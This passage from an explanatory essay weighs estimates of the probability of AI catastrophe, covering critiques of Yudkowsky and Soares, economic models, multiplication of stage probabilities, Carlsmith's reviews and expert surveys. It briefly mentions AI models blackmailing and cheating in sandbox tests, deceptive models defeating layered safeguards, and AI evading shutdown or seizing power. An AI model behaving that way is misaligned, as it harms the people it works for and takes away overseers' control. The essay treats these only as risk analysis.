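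A pessimist can reply that friendly behaviour was equally likely whether or not catastrophe is coming, which would leave their estimate at 95%. But if they count blackmail and cheating as evidence of catastrophe, they should lower their estimate when models do these things less often. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox tests should therefore lower it at least slightly, unless they think the models merely became better at recognising tests.

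The objection that the case for near-certainty can't be tested doesn't support a low estimate either. Barnett and colleagues predict that releasing AI and fixing its faults will keep working, which is also a claim about systems nobody has built. Only building a superintelligence would fully test either prediction.

### A claim or a confidence level

The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book in 2025, puts the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 40%, and favours many partial measures over a single drastic one. Several critics worry that certainty makes such measures look pointless. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who estimates the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, thinks the book leaves readers believing that everything except a ban is futile. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.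 Collier says that other safety organisations consider such policies impossible to carry out and ruinous for the world economy.

Harms replies that the critics have misunderstood the book. It argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. He even thinks that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake, because nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial subject after reading one book. He says the authors' pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and failing to find them.

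Harms is right that an argument for a claim is different from an argument for a probability. But if, as his defence concedes, the book shouldn't make a reader nearly certain, near-certainty has to rest on the experience of a small group of researchers, which outsiders can't easily examine. Their failure to solve alignment is evidence that it is hard, but weaker evidence that others will fail too, especially if they have more people and better tools.

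Harms also denies that the book is hopeless. He says pessimists "predict conditional doom, but also conditional hope", since humans still control the world and can choose to stop. A ban would allow more time for alignment research, which Harms does at MIRI. He disagrees with Bentham's Bulldog mainly about whether this research can succeed without a slowdown in AI development.

A high estimate doesn't by itself favour a ban over partial measures. Suppose campaigning for a ban has a one in five chance of preventing superintelligence, and otherwise changes nothing. The campaign would lower a 95% risk to 76%, or a 20% risk to 16%. Partial measures that cut the risk by a third would do better in both cases, lowering it to 63% or 13%. To prefer the campaign, a person has to believe that partial measures would achieve very little. Yudkowsky and Soares do believe this, and anyone who wants them to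 support a different policy would have to persuade them otherwise.

### Paying to avoid a small risk

Strong action doesn't require near-certainty. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who decides for humanity whether to build AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. If AI takes over and is well aligned, growth could reach 30% a year because slow human decisions no longer hold it back. If the AI is misaligned, everyone dies immediately.

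How much risk the planner will accept depends mostly on how much people benefit from becoming richer. Growiec and Prettner measure wellbeing with the formula

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here C is consumption relative to the minimum people need to survive, and θ (theta) measures aversion to risk. The higher θ is, the faster the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If θ is above 1, wellbeing can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. If θ is 1 or less, there is no upper limit. (At exactly 1, wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption.) With 30% growth, and a 3% yearly discount on future wellbeing, the planner would accept these risks:

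| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion of 1.5, because most studies put people's risk aversion above 1. At that value, even the low end of MacAskill's range is more than three times too high.

The 0.28% figure, however, depends heavily on how much people already consume relative to what they need to survive. The published results imply that they consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With θ at 1.5, such people have more than 99% of the wellbeing that unlimited wealth could give them, so the planner has almost nothing to gain from faster growth. If people consumed only 20 times the minimum, the acceptable risk under the same formulas would be about 14%.

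The case for spending money on safety is much sturdier. Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to be sure of a good outcome. They set θ at 1, which makes the planner more willing to gamble. If *p* is the chance of immediate extinction and V is the value of the good future in the model's units, the highest share worth paying is

share = 1 − e^(−*p*V)

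Under the same assumptions about growth and discounting, V is about 20.8, so removing a 10% risk is worth 87.5% of consumption. If people consumed only 20 times the minimum, V would be about 13, and the planner would still pay 73%. The planner would pay about 25% of consumption to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later. That figure stays above 10% under every combination of growth and discount rates that Growiec and Prettner tried.

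By comparison, they cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, less than a millionth of its economic output. Spending has risen since but is still far below the levels in the model. The calculation gives the value of complete safety but doesn't show that anyone can buy it. If researchers don't know how to use more money, a smaller budget or a delay may make more sense.

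### How long to wait

The size of the risk affects how long a delay is justified. If an aligned superintelligence would immediately put an end to death, each year of delay would mean about 60 million deaths, or 0.7% of the world's population. If we count only people alive today, a delay is then worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points per year of delay.

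If superintelligence would soon end death and only people alive today count, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% could justify a delay of less than a year and a half, even if it removed the risk completely. At 10% the limit would be about fourteen years, and at 95% more than a lifetime. A real delay may reduce the risk only a little, which would make these limits shorter. About 3.5% of the population would die during a five-year pause, so someone who puts the risk at 10% should support it only if they expect it to bring the risk below 6.5%. Counting future generations would justify much longer delays, as would doubting that superintelligence could end death so quickly.

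At a 95% chance of catastrophe, these sums favour a halt until somebody finds a much safer method, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want. At 10%, far more spending on safety makes sense, and so does a pause of several years if researchers can use the time well. At 1%, the case for a long pause depends mainly on how much weight we give future generations, but short delays for testing and large research budgets are still easy to justify.

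## Does multiplying steps understate the risk?

Bentham's Bulldog reached an estimate of 2.6% for misaligned AI by multiplying five numbers. Yudkowsky distrusts estimates made this way because, he argues, splitting an event into enough stages can make it look unlikely even if it later happens. If he is right, the same problem affects Carlsmith's six premises.

Both sides accept that multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. They disagree about whether people can estimate those probabilities accurately.

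### Five chances to avoid doom

Bentham's Bulldog listed five things that could stop misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone. After they talked, Max Harms restated the list in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, in a form that Bentham's Bulldog accepted. Each chance in the table is conditional on everything above it having failed.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance it works | Chance it fails | Chance that everything so far fails |
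|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could decide to seize power | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes the large majority of such AI safe | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Researchers invent better alignment methods in time, and developers use them | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| People catch a dangerous AI, shut it down and ban such systems until alignment works | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Even advanced AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

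The whole calculation is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog is hopeful about ordinary training because existing models mostly behave well, and about better methods because AI could do much of the research. He expects a disaster larger than Chernobyl before any AI can take over, and thinks people would probably respond by shutting the technology down. For the last row, he points out that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have conquered the world from inside a computer. He originally gave this row 30%, which made the total 2.3%, but lowered the 30% after learning that advanced models could probably run on a home computer.

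He also uses multiplication to argue against Yudkowsky and Soares. Someone who gives each of the five safeguards a 90% chance of failing gets only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five fail. To reach 90% overall, the individual chances would have to average about 98%.

### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six such chances multiply to about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had survived four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

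Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015. The mistake was more likely in the probabilities given to the later stages. A candidate who survives four difficult stages is probably much stronger than he first looked, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be well above 50%.

In *the multiple stage fallacy*, originally a Facebook post, Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast to illustrate a more general error, which he had previously called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. People who have learned to avoid it may give too much weight to a long list of requirements.

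The multiple stage fallacy has three parts. One is failing to update enough on the earlier stages. A forecaster may write "given that Trump wins the first four stages" and still picture the weak candidate of the previous summer. Another is ignoring other routes to the same outcome. Trump won enough delegates before the party convention to avoid the fight Silver had listed as the last stage.

The third part is giving every stage a middling number because anything higher feels overconfident. Five stages at 60% multiply to 8%, and ten multiply to 0.6%. To match the market price in March 2016, a forecaster would have needed to estimate about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Someone who hadn't seen the price might have thought both numbers were reckless.

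Yudkowsky concluded that people should avoid this style of reasoning. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman disagreed. Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, or freezing people after death, would lead to their revival. Kaufman replied that he had made every number conditional on the earlier steps, and that he could see only one realistic route to revival. He conceded that it is very hard to judge the next step as if several surprising things had really happened first.

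Kaufman's evidence that the method works comes from business. Companies often estimate how many people will become customers by multiplying the share who get through each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. But a company can measure what share of the people who reach one step go on to the next. Nobody has a record of civilisations that failed to align their AI, so anyone estimating the chance of doom has to rely on imagination, which Kaufman admits is weak here.

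### Were the numbers already conditional?

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. He wrote that he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages", and that Trump's early successes made the later ones very likely, whereas AI could be misaligned and still fail to kill everyone. Harms replied that someone can call a number conditional without having updated enough, and accused him of all three parts of the fallacy.

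The charge of failing to update is strongest for the two rows about alignment. Bentham's Bulldog expects better methods to work partly because reinforcement learning can direct an AI's drives and the AI can be trained in many environments. But that estimate is supposed to apply only if ordinary training has already failed. Harms suggests combining the two rows into a single 91% chance that alignment succeeds. This leaves the total unchanged, since the two 30% chances of failure multiply to 9%, but it makes the optimism easier to see. If the failure of ordinary training lowered the chance that better methods work from 70% to 30%, the total would rise from 2.6% to 6.0%.

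Harms also lists routes that the five rows miss. Most AIs could be aligned while one power-hungry system held humanity hostage with a weapon able to kill all organic life. People could lose control gradually, or someone could use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity. Bentham's Bulldog has a good answer on misuse, which he counts in his separate 8%. The single rogue system is a more serious omission, since making the large majority of AIs safe might not be enough.

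The charge about middling numbers concerns the "outside view", which means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out. Bentham's Bulldog thought this view left considerable uncertainty about many of the steps to doom. Harms objects that nobody has an outside view of a world as specific as one in which training has failed and better methods have failed too. He imagines someone who asks, for each of the next hundred years, whether humanity will survive superintelligence that year. This person knows nothing in particular about 2093 and decides that a 99% chance of survival feels about right. Doing this for every year produces a 63% chance of doom.

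Bentham's Bulldog may have updated as much as he should. The test is whether the failures he lists would have a common cause.

### Hard worlds and easy worlds

Suppose humanity has four safeguards, and each fails half the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

Now suppose we don't know whether AI is hard or easy to control. In a hard world each safeguard fails 80% of the time, in an easy world each fails 20% of the time, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each safeguard taken alone still fails half the time, but the chance that all four fail is

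0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 20.6%

The risk more than triples because each failure is evidence that we live in a hard world. After one failure, the chance of a hard world rises from 50% to 80%, and after three it is above 98%. The correct conditional chances of failure for the four safeguards are therefore 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, which also multiply to 20.6%. A person who writes 50% for all four and calls each number conditional is claiming that earlier failures are no evidence about which world we live in.

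This matters for AI companies as well as forecasters. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists "defence in depth", the use of several imperfect layers of protection, among its core safety principles. If two techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail together only 1% of the time. But if the same deceptive model can defeat both, the second technique adds no protection against it.

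*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) finds a dependence of this kind among the four survival stories. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, Cappelen and colleagues' model gives a 6.25% chance of doom. But the best way to oversee a powerful AI may be with another AI, which works only if people can align the overseer. Grossi supposes that half of all oversight methods need aligned AI. If alignment has failed, oversight then has only a 25% chance of working, and the chance of doom rises to 9.4%. He then divides the methods into three equal groups, one of which depends on a successful ban, and gets 10.4%. These figures depend on how he divides the methods, so they are more useful as illustrations than as estimates.

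He also thinks trying one safeguard could weaken another. If a partial ban cut off funding for AI research and somebody built a powerful system anyway, the methods for controlling it might be out of date.

Dependence can also reduce the risk. If a frightening alignment failure made governments much more willing to shut AI down, that safeguard would be more reliable when people needed it. Bentham's Bulldog expects this, while Soares expects governments to waste any warning they get.

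### Twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for his premises. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects twelve of the replies, including two he added later. The table shows nine of these replies, with Carlsmith's numbers for comparison. It leaves out two premises, one about the incentives to build such systems and one about whether losing power would be a catastrophe.

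| Reviewer | Feasible by 2070 | Alignment much harder | Serious damage | Permanent loss of power | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
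| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |

Two anonymous reviewers gave estimates of 2% and less than 0.001%. Soares used a version with three premises and got more than 77%, nearly four million times Thorstad's estimate.

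Two premises make Thorstad's total so low. He gave a 0.1% chance that building an aligned system would be much harder than building one that merely looks safe, and a 0.5% chance that any damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's 40% for each and kept his own numbers for the other premises, his total would have been 0.7%.

Ordinary disagreements can also produce very different totals. Garfinkel thought that developers might find it easy to select AI systems that don't seek power, while Kokotajlo expected alignment to be difficult and the response to warning shots to be poor. Their estimates differ by at most a factor of five on any one premise, but the products of their six estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Alignment contributes most to the gap, followed by the permanent loss of power and feasibility.

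Progress in AI has made the lowest numbers for feasibility hard to defend. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that the relevant systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. Raising this to 90% without changing his other answers would increase his overall estimate from about 2% to about 15%. The same change would bring Aschenbrenner's estimate only to about 2%, since it was low mainly because he expected people to correct any failures.

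Kokotajlo worried that the format would push his answer down. His six numbers multiply to about 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65%. A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, later answered similar questions. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports an overall probability of 1%, while the group's median answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.2%. The fallacy would produce such a gap, but the gap doesn't prove that the fallacy occurred, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products.

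### Listing what survival requires

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares objected to the format of Carlsmith's argument as well as to the numbers. He pointed out that people who try to look reasonably uncertain tend towards 50% for each step. An argument with *n* steps then gives a total of about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith had made the argument with three steps and with six, and Soares found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% estimate lay between these two values.

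Soares found the same effect in his own answers. His numbers for the three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly filled in the six-step version, he got 69%.

The bias reverses if we list what survival requires instead of what catastrophe requires. In Soares's example, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research community that takes the danger seriously. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% puts the chance of survival at 22.5% and the chance of doom at 77.5%, even though the individual numbers look no more extreme than Carlsmith's.

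Carlsmith replied that humanity would have some chance of surviving without all three. For example, people might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, or a less competent research community might solve a fairly easy version of the problem. He thinks some claims do require many things to happen, such as a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. A good argument should have as many steps as its claim requires, and he thinks the case for doom requires at least three: advanced AI arrives, aligning it is a real problem, and people fail to solve it.

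He also agreed that he should look for factors that would make several steps fail together, such as a fast takeoff, general incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he doubted that the technical difficulty of alignment had much to do with when AI arrives or how well society responds.

Lifland thought that Carlsmith's framing makes readers ask whether a particular AI, or group of AIs, will take over. To be safe, humanity has to reach a situation in which no developer anywhere releases such a system, which sounds much harder. The 60% chance that Bentham's Bulldog gives to a shutdown raises the same problem, because people would have to notice the danger, switch off the AI, ban similar systems worldwide and keep the ban until researchers solved alignment. For all four to have a 60% chance of happening, each would need a chance of about 88%, given that the earlier ones had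 happened.

Multiplying many steps doesn't have to produce a low probability of doom. Liron Shapira, who hosts a series of debates about AI doom, lists eleven claims that could each give someone a reason to reject the idea. One blogger assessed all eleven in 2026 and still estimated a 42% chance of doom, because most of the claims seemed very unlikely to be true. Multiplying understates the risk only when people give middling probabilities to steps that deserve high ones.

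Listing both the steps to doom and the requirements for survival is therefore a useful check. If someone's steps multiply to 5% and their requirements to 22.5%, the two results leave 72.5% unaccounted for, so at least one is wrong.

### Allowing for a mistaken model

Even a careful calculation may rest on a mistaken picture of the world. One way to allow for this is to average its result with the estimate from a rival picture, weighted by how likely each is to be right. Suppose four people each give a 10% weight to a model in which doom is 50% likely:

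| Original estimate | Estimate after averaging |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 2.6% | 7.3% |
| 40% | 41% |
| 95% | 90.5% |

The lowest estimate rises five-hundredfold and Bentham's Bulldog's nearly triples, while the 40% estimate barely changes. The person who started at 95% still expects doom, but their estimated chance of survival almost doubles, from 5% to 9.5%. Very low and very high estimates both require great confidence that the other side is wrong.

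Lower estimates can't pull a small number down nearly as far as higher ones can pull it up. If Bentham's Bulldog gave a 10% weight to a model with no risk, his 2.6% would fall only to 2.3%. He recognises this asymmetry and gives an example in which someone starts at 1%, then puts 90% weight on that figure, 2% on a risk of 30%, and 8% on no risk. Their estimate rises to 1.5%, even though they consider the lower alternative four times as likely as the higher one.

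The blogger who reached 42% in 2026 lowered it to 17.4% by averaging it with a superforecaster estimate of 0.88%, which got 60% of the weight. A year earlier, the same eleven claims had given 37.5%, which the blogger cut to 3.4% by multiplying it by several factors, partly because superforecasters were much less worried. Most of the rise from 3.4% to 17.4% came from the change of method.

Unknown possibilities are harder to include. Grossi considers adding a fifth layer to the survival model for stories nobody has thought of. If that layer has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. But if it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the probability falls to 0.4%. He concludes that there is no sensible way to choose the number. Harms argues that humanity could also lose control in ways nobody has listed.

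The weight given to a rival model also needs a justification. Otherwise a person could raise any risk to 5% by finding someone who puts it at 50% and giving them a 10% chance of being right. The rivals here include people Bentham's Bulldog respects, such as Lifland and Scott Alexander, who put the risk at around one in three. He is wary of deferring to them because he thinks they hold unusual views on several other subjects, though he doesn't find an estimate near 30% "totally insane". Harms thinks that Bentham's Bulldog, by his own standards, should be closer to Toby Ord's one in ten. Giving 24% weight to an estimate of one in three would be enough to raise his own to one in ten.

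## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show

Between 2022 and 2026, researchers asked AI scientists, superforecasters, leaders of safety organisations, the audience at a public talk and language models for their p(doom). The groups' median answers ranged from 0.38% to about 50%, so anyone who averages their own estimate with other people's can get very different results depending on whose they include.

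| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | The same | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| Language models, November 2026 | The same as the AI researchers | 10% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
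| People waiting to hear a talk by Nate Soares, March 2026 | The same as the AI researchers, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

The estimates differ partly because the questions cover different outcomes, deadlines and conditions. But even when the superforecasters and the AI experts answered the same question, their medians differed by a factor of eight.

### AI researchers in 2023

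The best-known figure comes from a survey that Katja Grace has led several times since 2016. In autumn 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the survey, says each person received one of three versions of the main question, chosen at random. The most general version asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

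According to Kauk, 1,321 researchers answered that version. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Five people who answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would have the same median and mean. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that the typical AI researcher sees a one in twenty chance of doom or that researchers on average see a one in six chance.

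The second version added a deadline of 100 years, and the median stayed at 5%. Either the researchers expected nearly all of the danger within a century or they paid little attention to the deadline. The third version asked about catastrophe caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe and can't be more likely than all of them together. Each researcher saw a randomly chosen version, so a difference between the groups is an unlikely explanation. People probably find a catastrophe easier to believe in when the question describes how it would happen.

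Grace takes the similar answers to all versions of the question as a sign that the result is robust. That seems fair if the claim is only that the median researcher gives at least 5%. But one change of wording doubled the answer when it should have lowered it, which is a reason not to treat 5% as a measurement, and Grace calls the forecasts inconsistent and unreliable. She also suspects that many respondents were thinking of disempowerment or other very bad outcomes rather than literal extinction.

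These answers are three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in June 2026 AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon".

### The 85% who didn't reply

Only about 15% of the researchers Grace contacted took part. If people who worry about AI were much more likely to respond, the published median would be too high.

Grace replies that most people didn't know what the survey was about when they opened it. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and her team offered payment to attract people with no special interest. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, which means few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines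 also gave a median of 5%, so a rush of activists to take part can't explain the result.

Sceptics might also have biased the results by refusing to take part because they consider such surveys silly or harmful. In 2024 Grace's team asked people why they had declined. Only twelve answered, and two of them said they disliked what the research might lead to, such as a slowdown in AI. Grace thinks 10% would be a high guess for the share of non-respondents with motives like these.

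Of every 100 people invited, 15 replied. Suppose that 10% of the other 85 were sceptics who would all have answered below 5%, and that the rest resembled the people who replied. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the published answers, which AI Impacts reports is also 5%. If half of the 85 were sceptics, the true median would be at the 13th percentile, which is presumably far lower. The result therefore depends on how many sceptics declined to reply, and twelve replies are weak evidence about that.

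People who took their first degree in Asia, however, replied less often than average and gave higher probabilities, so correcting for their underrepresentation might raise the estimates slightly.

People who write "5%" may really mean a tiny risk. The organisers of a forecasting tournament gave some members of the public examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. Grace points out that someone who wants to express a minuscule risk as a whole percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5. She would also expect reflection to lower estimates if 5% were only a slip, but researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than other researchers. The lightning example may have lowered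 people's answers, just as the percentage format raised them. In either case, the wording of a question easily sways people who have no settled estimate.

### What researchers worry about most

A larger survey gives a very different impression of the profession. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed, in June and July 2024, 4,260 researchers who had posted papers online. They object to asking scientists for probabilities of extinction, because this treats scientists as if they had special access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They instead asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

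Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Another 4% of the answers were about alignment and control, and 1% about human disempowerment. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 8.4%. Most respondents (87%) thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

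Grace in turn criticises this survey for its response rate, which she puts at 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% because they count everyone who started the survey. About 4.3% of the people they wrote to ended up in the final data. Grace's 15% also counts everyone who started, so her rate is about twice as high when measured the same way. Both rates are too low to rule out serious bias.

The two results are compatible. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity, be almost certain that it will flood the internet with lies, and worry more about the lies. A question about respondents' single greatest worry can't distinguish that researcher from one who considers extinction impossible. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, but 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial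 general intelligence is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The answers do show that extinction was not on most researchers' minds in 2024.

Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But a researcher could favour that policy with a p(doom) of either 2% or 60%.

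### Superforecasters and experts

AI researchers know about AI but have no particular training in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine the two kinds of expertise in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams where they exchanged arguments and could revise their forecasts. The institute offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

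The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the median AI expert's was 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Individuals differed far more than the groups did. Seven participants put the chance of extinction at zero, and the middle 90% of the remaining estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%.

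The organisers had hoped that months of argument would bring the groups together, but the gap hardly narrowed. This is odd, because people who respect each other's judgement should normally move closer when they learn they disagree. But some superforecasters doubted that the experts were a fair sample, since people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers for a living. Some experts, in turn, questioned whether skill at predicting elections and wars carries over to a technology without precedent.

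In 2023 the institute looked more closely at the disagreement in a project it published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent about eight weeks reading and debating. At the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it at 20%.

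Misunderstanding explained little of this disagreement, as each side could describe the other's arguments well. The two sides also mostly agreed about the next few years. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. The best one they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and evading shutdown. They estimated that even this answer would close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides.

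The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median estimate of 30% for a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. So most of the sceptics didn't think AI was safe, but they believed that the world usually changes slowly and that anyone who predicts an upheaval within decades needs very strong evidence. People with p(doom)s of 0.12% and 20% can disagree mainly about when the danger arrives.

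### Three years later

Many of the tournament's questions had short deadlines, so the institute could score them by mid-2025. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both groups badly underestimated AI progress.

The most striking miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best secondary-school students. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

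The experts were less wrong, which is some reason to trust them more. If we began by thinking each group equally likely to understand AI progress better, the Olympiad result would shift the odds towards the experts by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7, and raise our confidence in them from 50% to 79%. The other three results also favour the experts, but they aren't independent tests, because someone who expects fast progress on one measure will expect it on the rest.

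Accurate forecasts of AI progress also don't guarantee accurate forecasts of extinction. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short questions and their estimates of existential risk. The misses still matter for anyone whose low estimate relied on AI developing slowly. For example, a superforecaster might have reached 0.38% partly by giving dangerously capable AI only a 10% chance of arriving this century. If they now gave it 90% and changed nothing else, their estimate would rise to 3.4%, slightly above the experts' old median. A superforecaster who had always expected such AI, and trusted people to control it, would have much less to revise.

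### Does knowing the arguments raise the number?

One explanation for the low estimates is that many AI scientists have never studied the case for catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. Of these, 63% knew no more about instrumental convergence than its name, and a third knew no more than the name of the alignment problem.

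The respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group was less familiar with AI safety terms. Even so, 77% of all respondents, including many who thought the risks overstated, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

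Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts might change sceptics' minds. This would follow if people who learn the arguments find them convincing. But familiarity could just as well reflect self-selection, because people who already find AI frightening are more likely to read about it and pick up the terms than people who find the idea absurd. Similarly, people who can define a "rising sign" are more likely to believe in astrology, but this isn't evidence that astrology is true.

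Field's recruitment method makes self-selection more likely. Most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety to which Field also belonged. They strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. Any sample that includes such a group would show a correlation between familiarity and worry, whether or not the arguments for worrying are good.

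Grace's much larger survey suggests that familiarity has little effect on ordinary researchers' estimates. Those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave about the same probabilities as those who had hardly thought about them, or somewhat higher ones.

A better test would present the arguments to people and see whether they change their minds. A public event at Harvard in March 2026 came close to this. Nate Soares summarised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

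Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who didn't. Afterwards, nine of the 15 with little prior knowledge had raised their estimates and none had lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Hearing the case seems to raise newcomers' estimates, at least in the short term. People who already know it change their estimates little, perhaps because they have also heard the counterarguments.

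The headline rise in the median, from 50% to 70%, exaggerates the effect because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move between the midpoints of those ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people who had just heard a speaker argue that the risk is high may have felt some pressure to agree.

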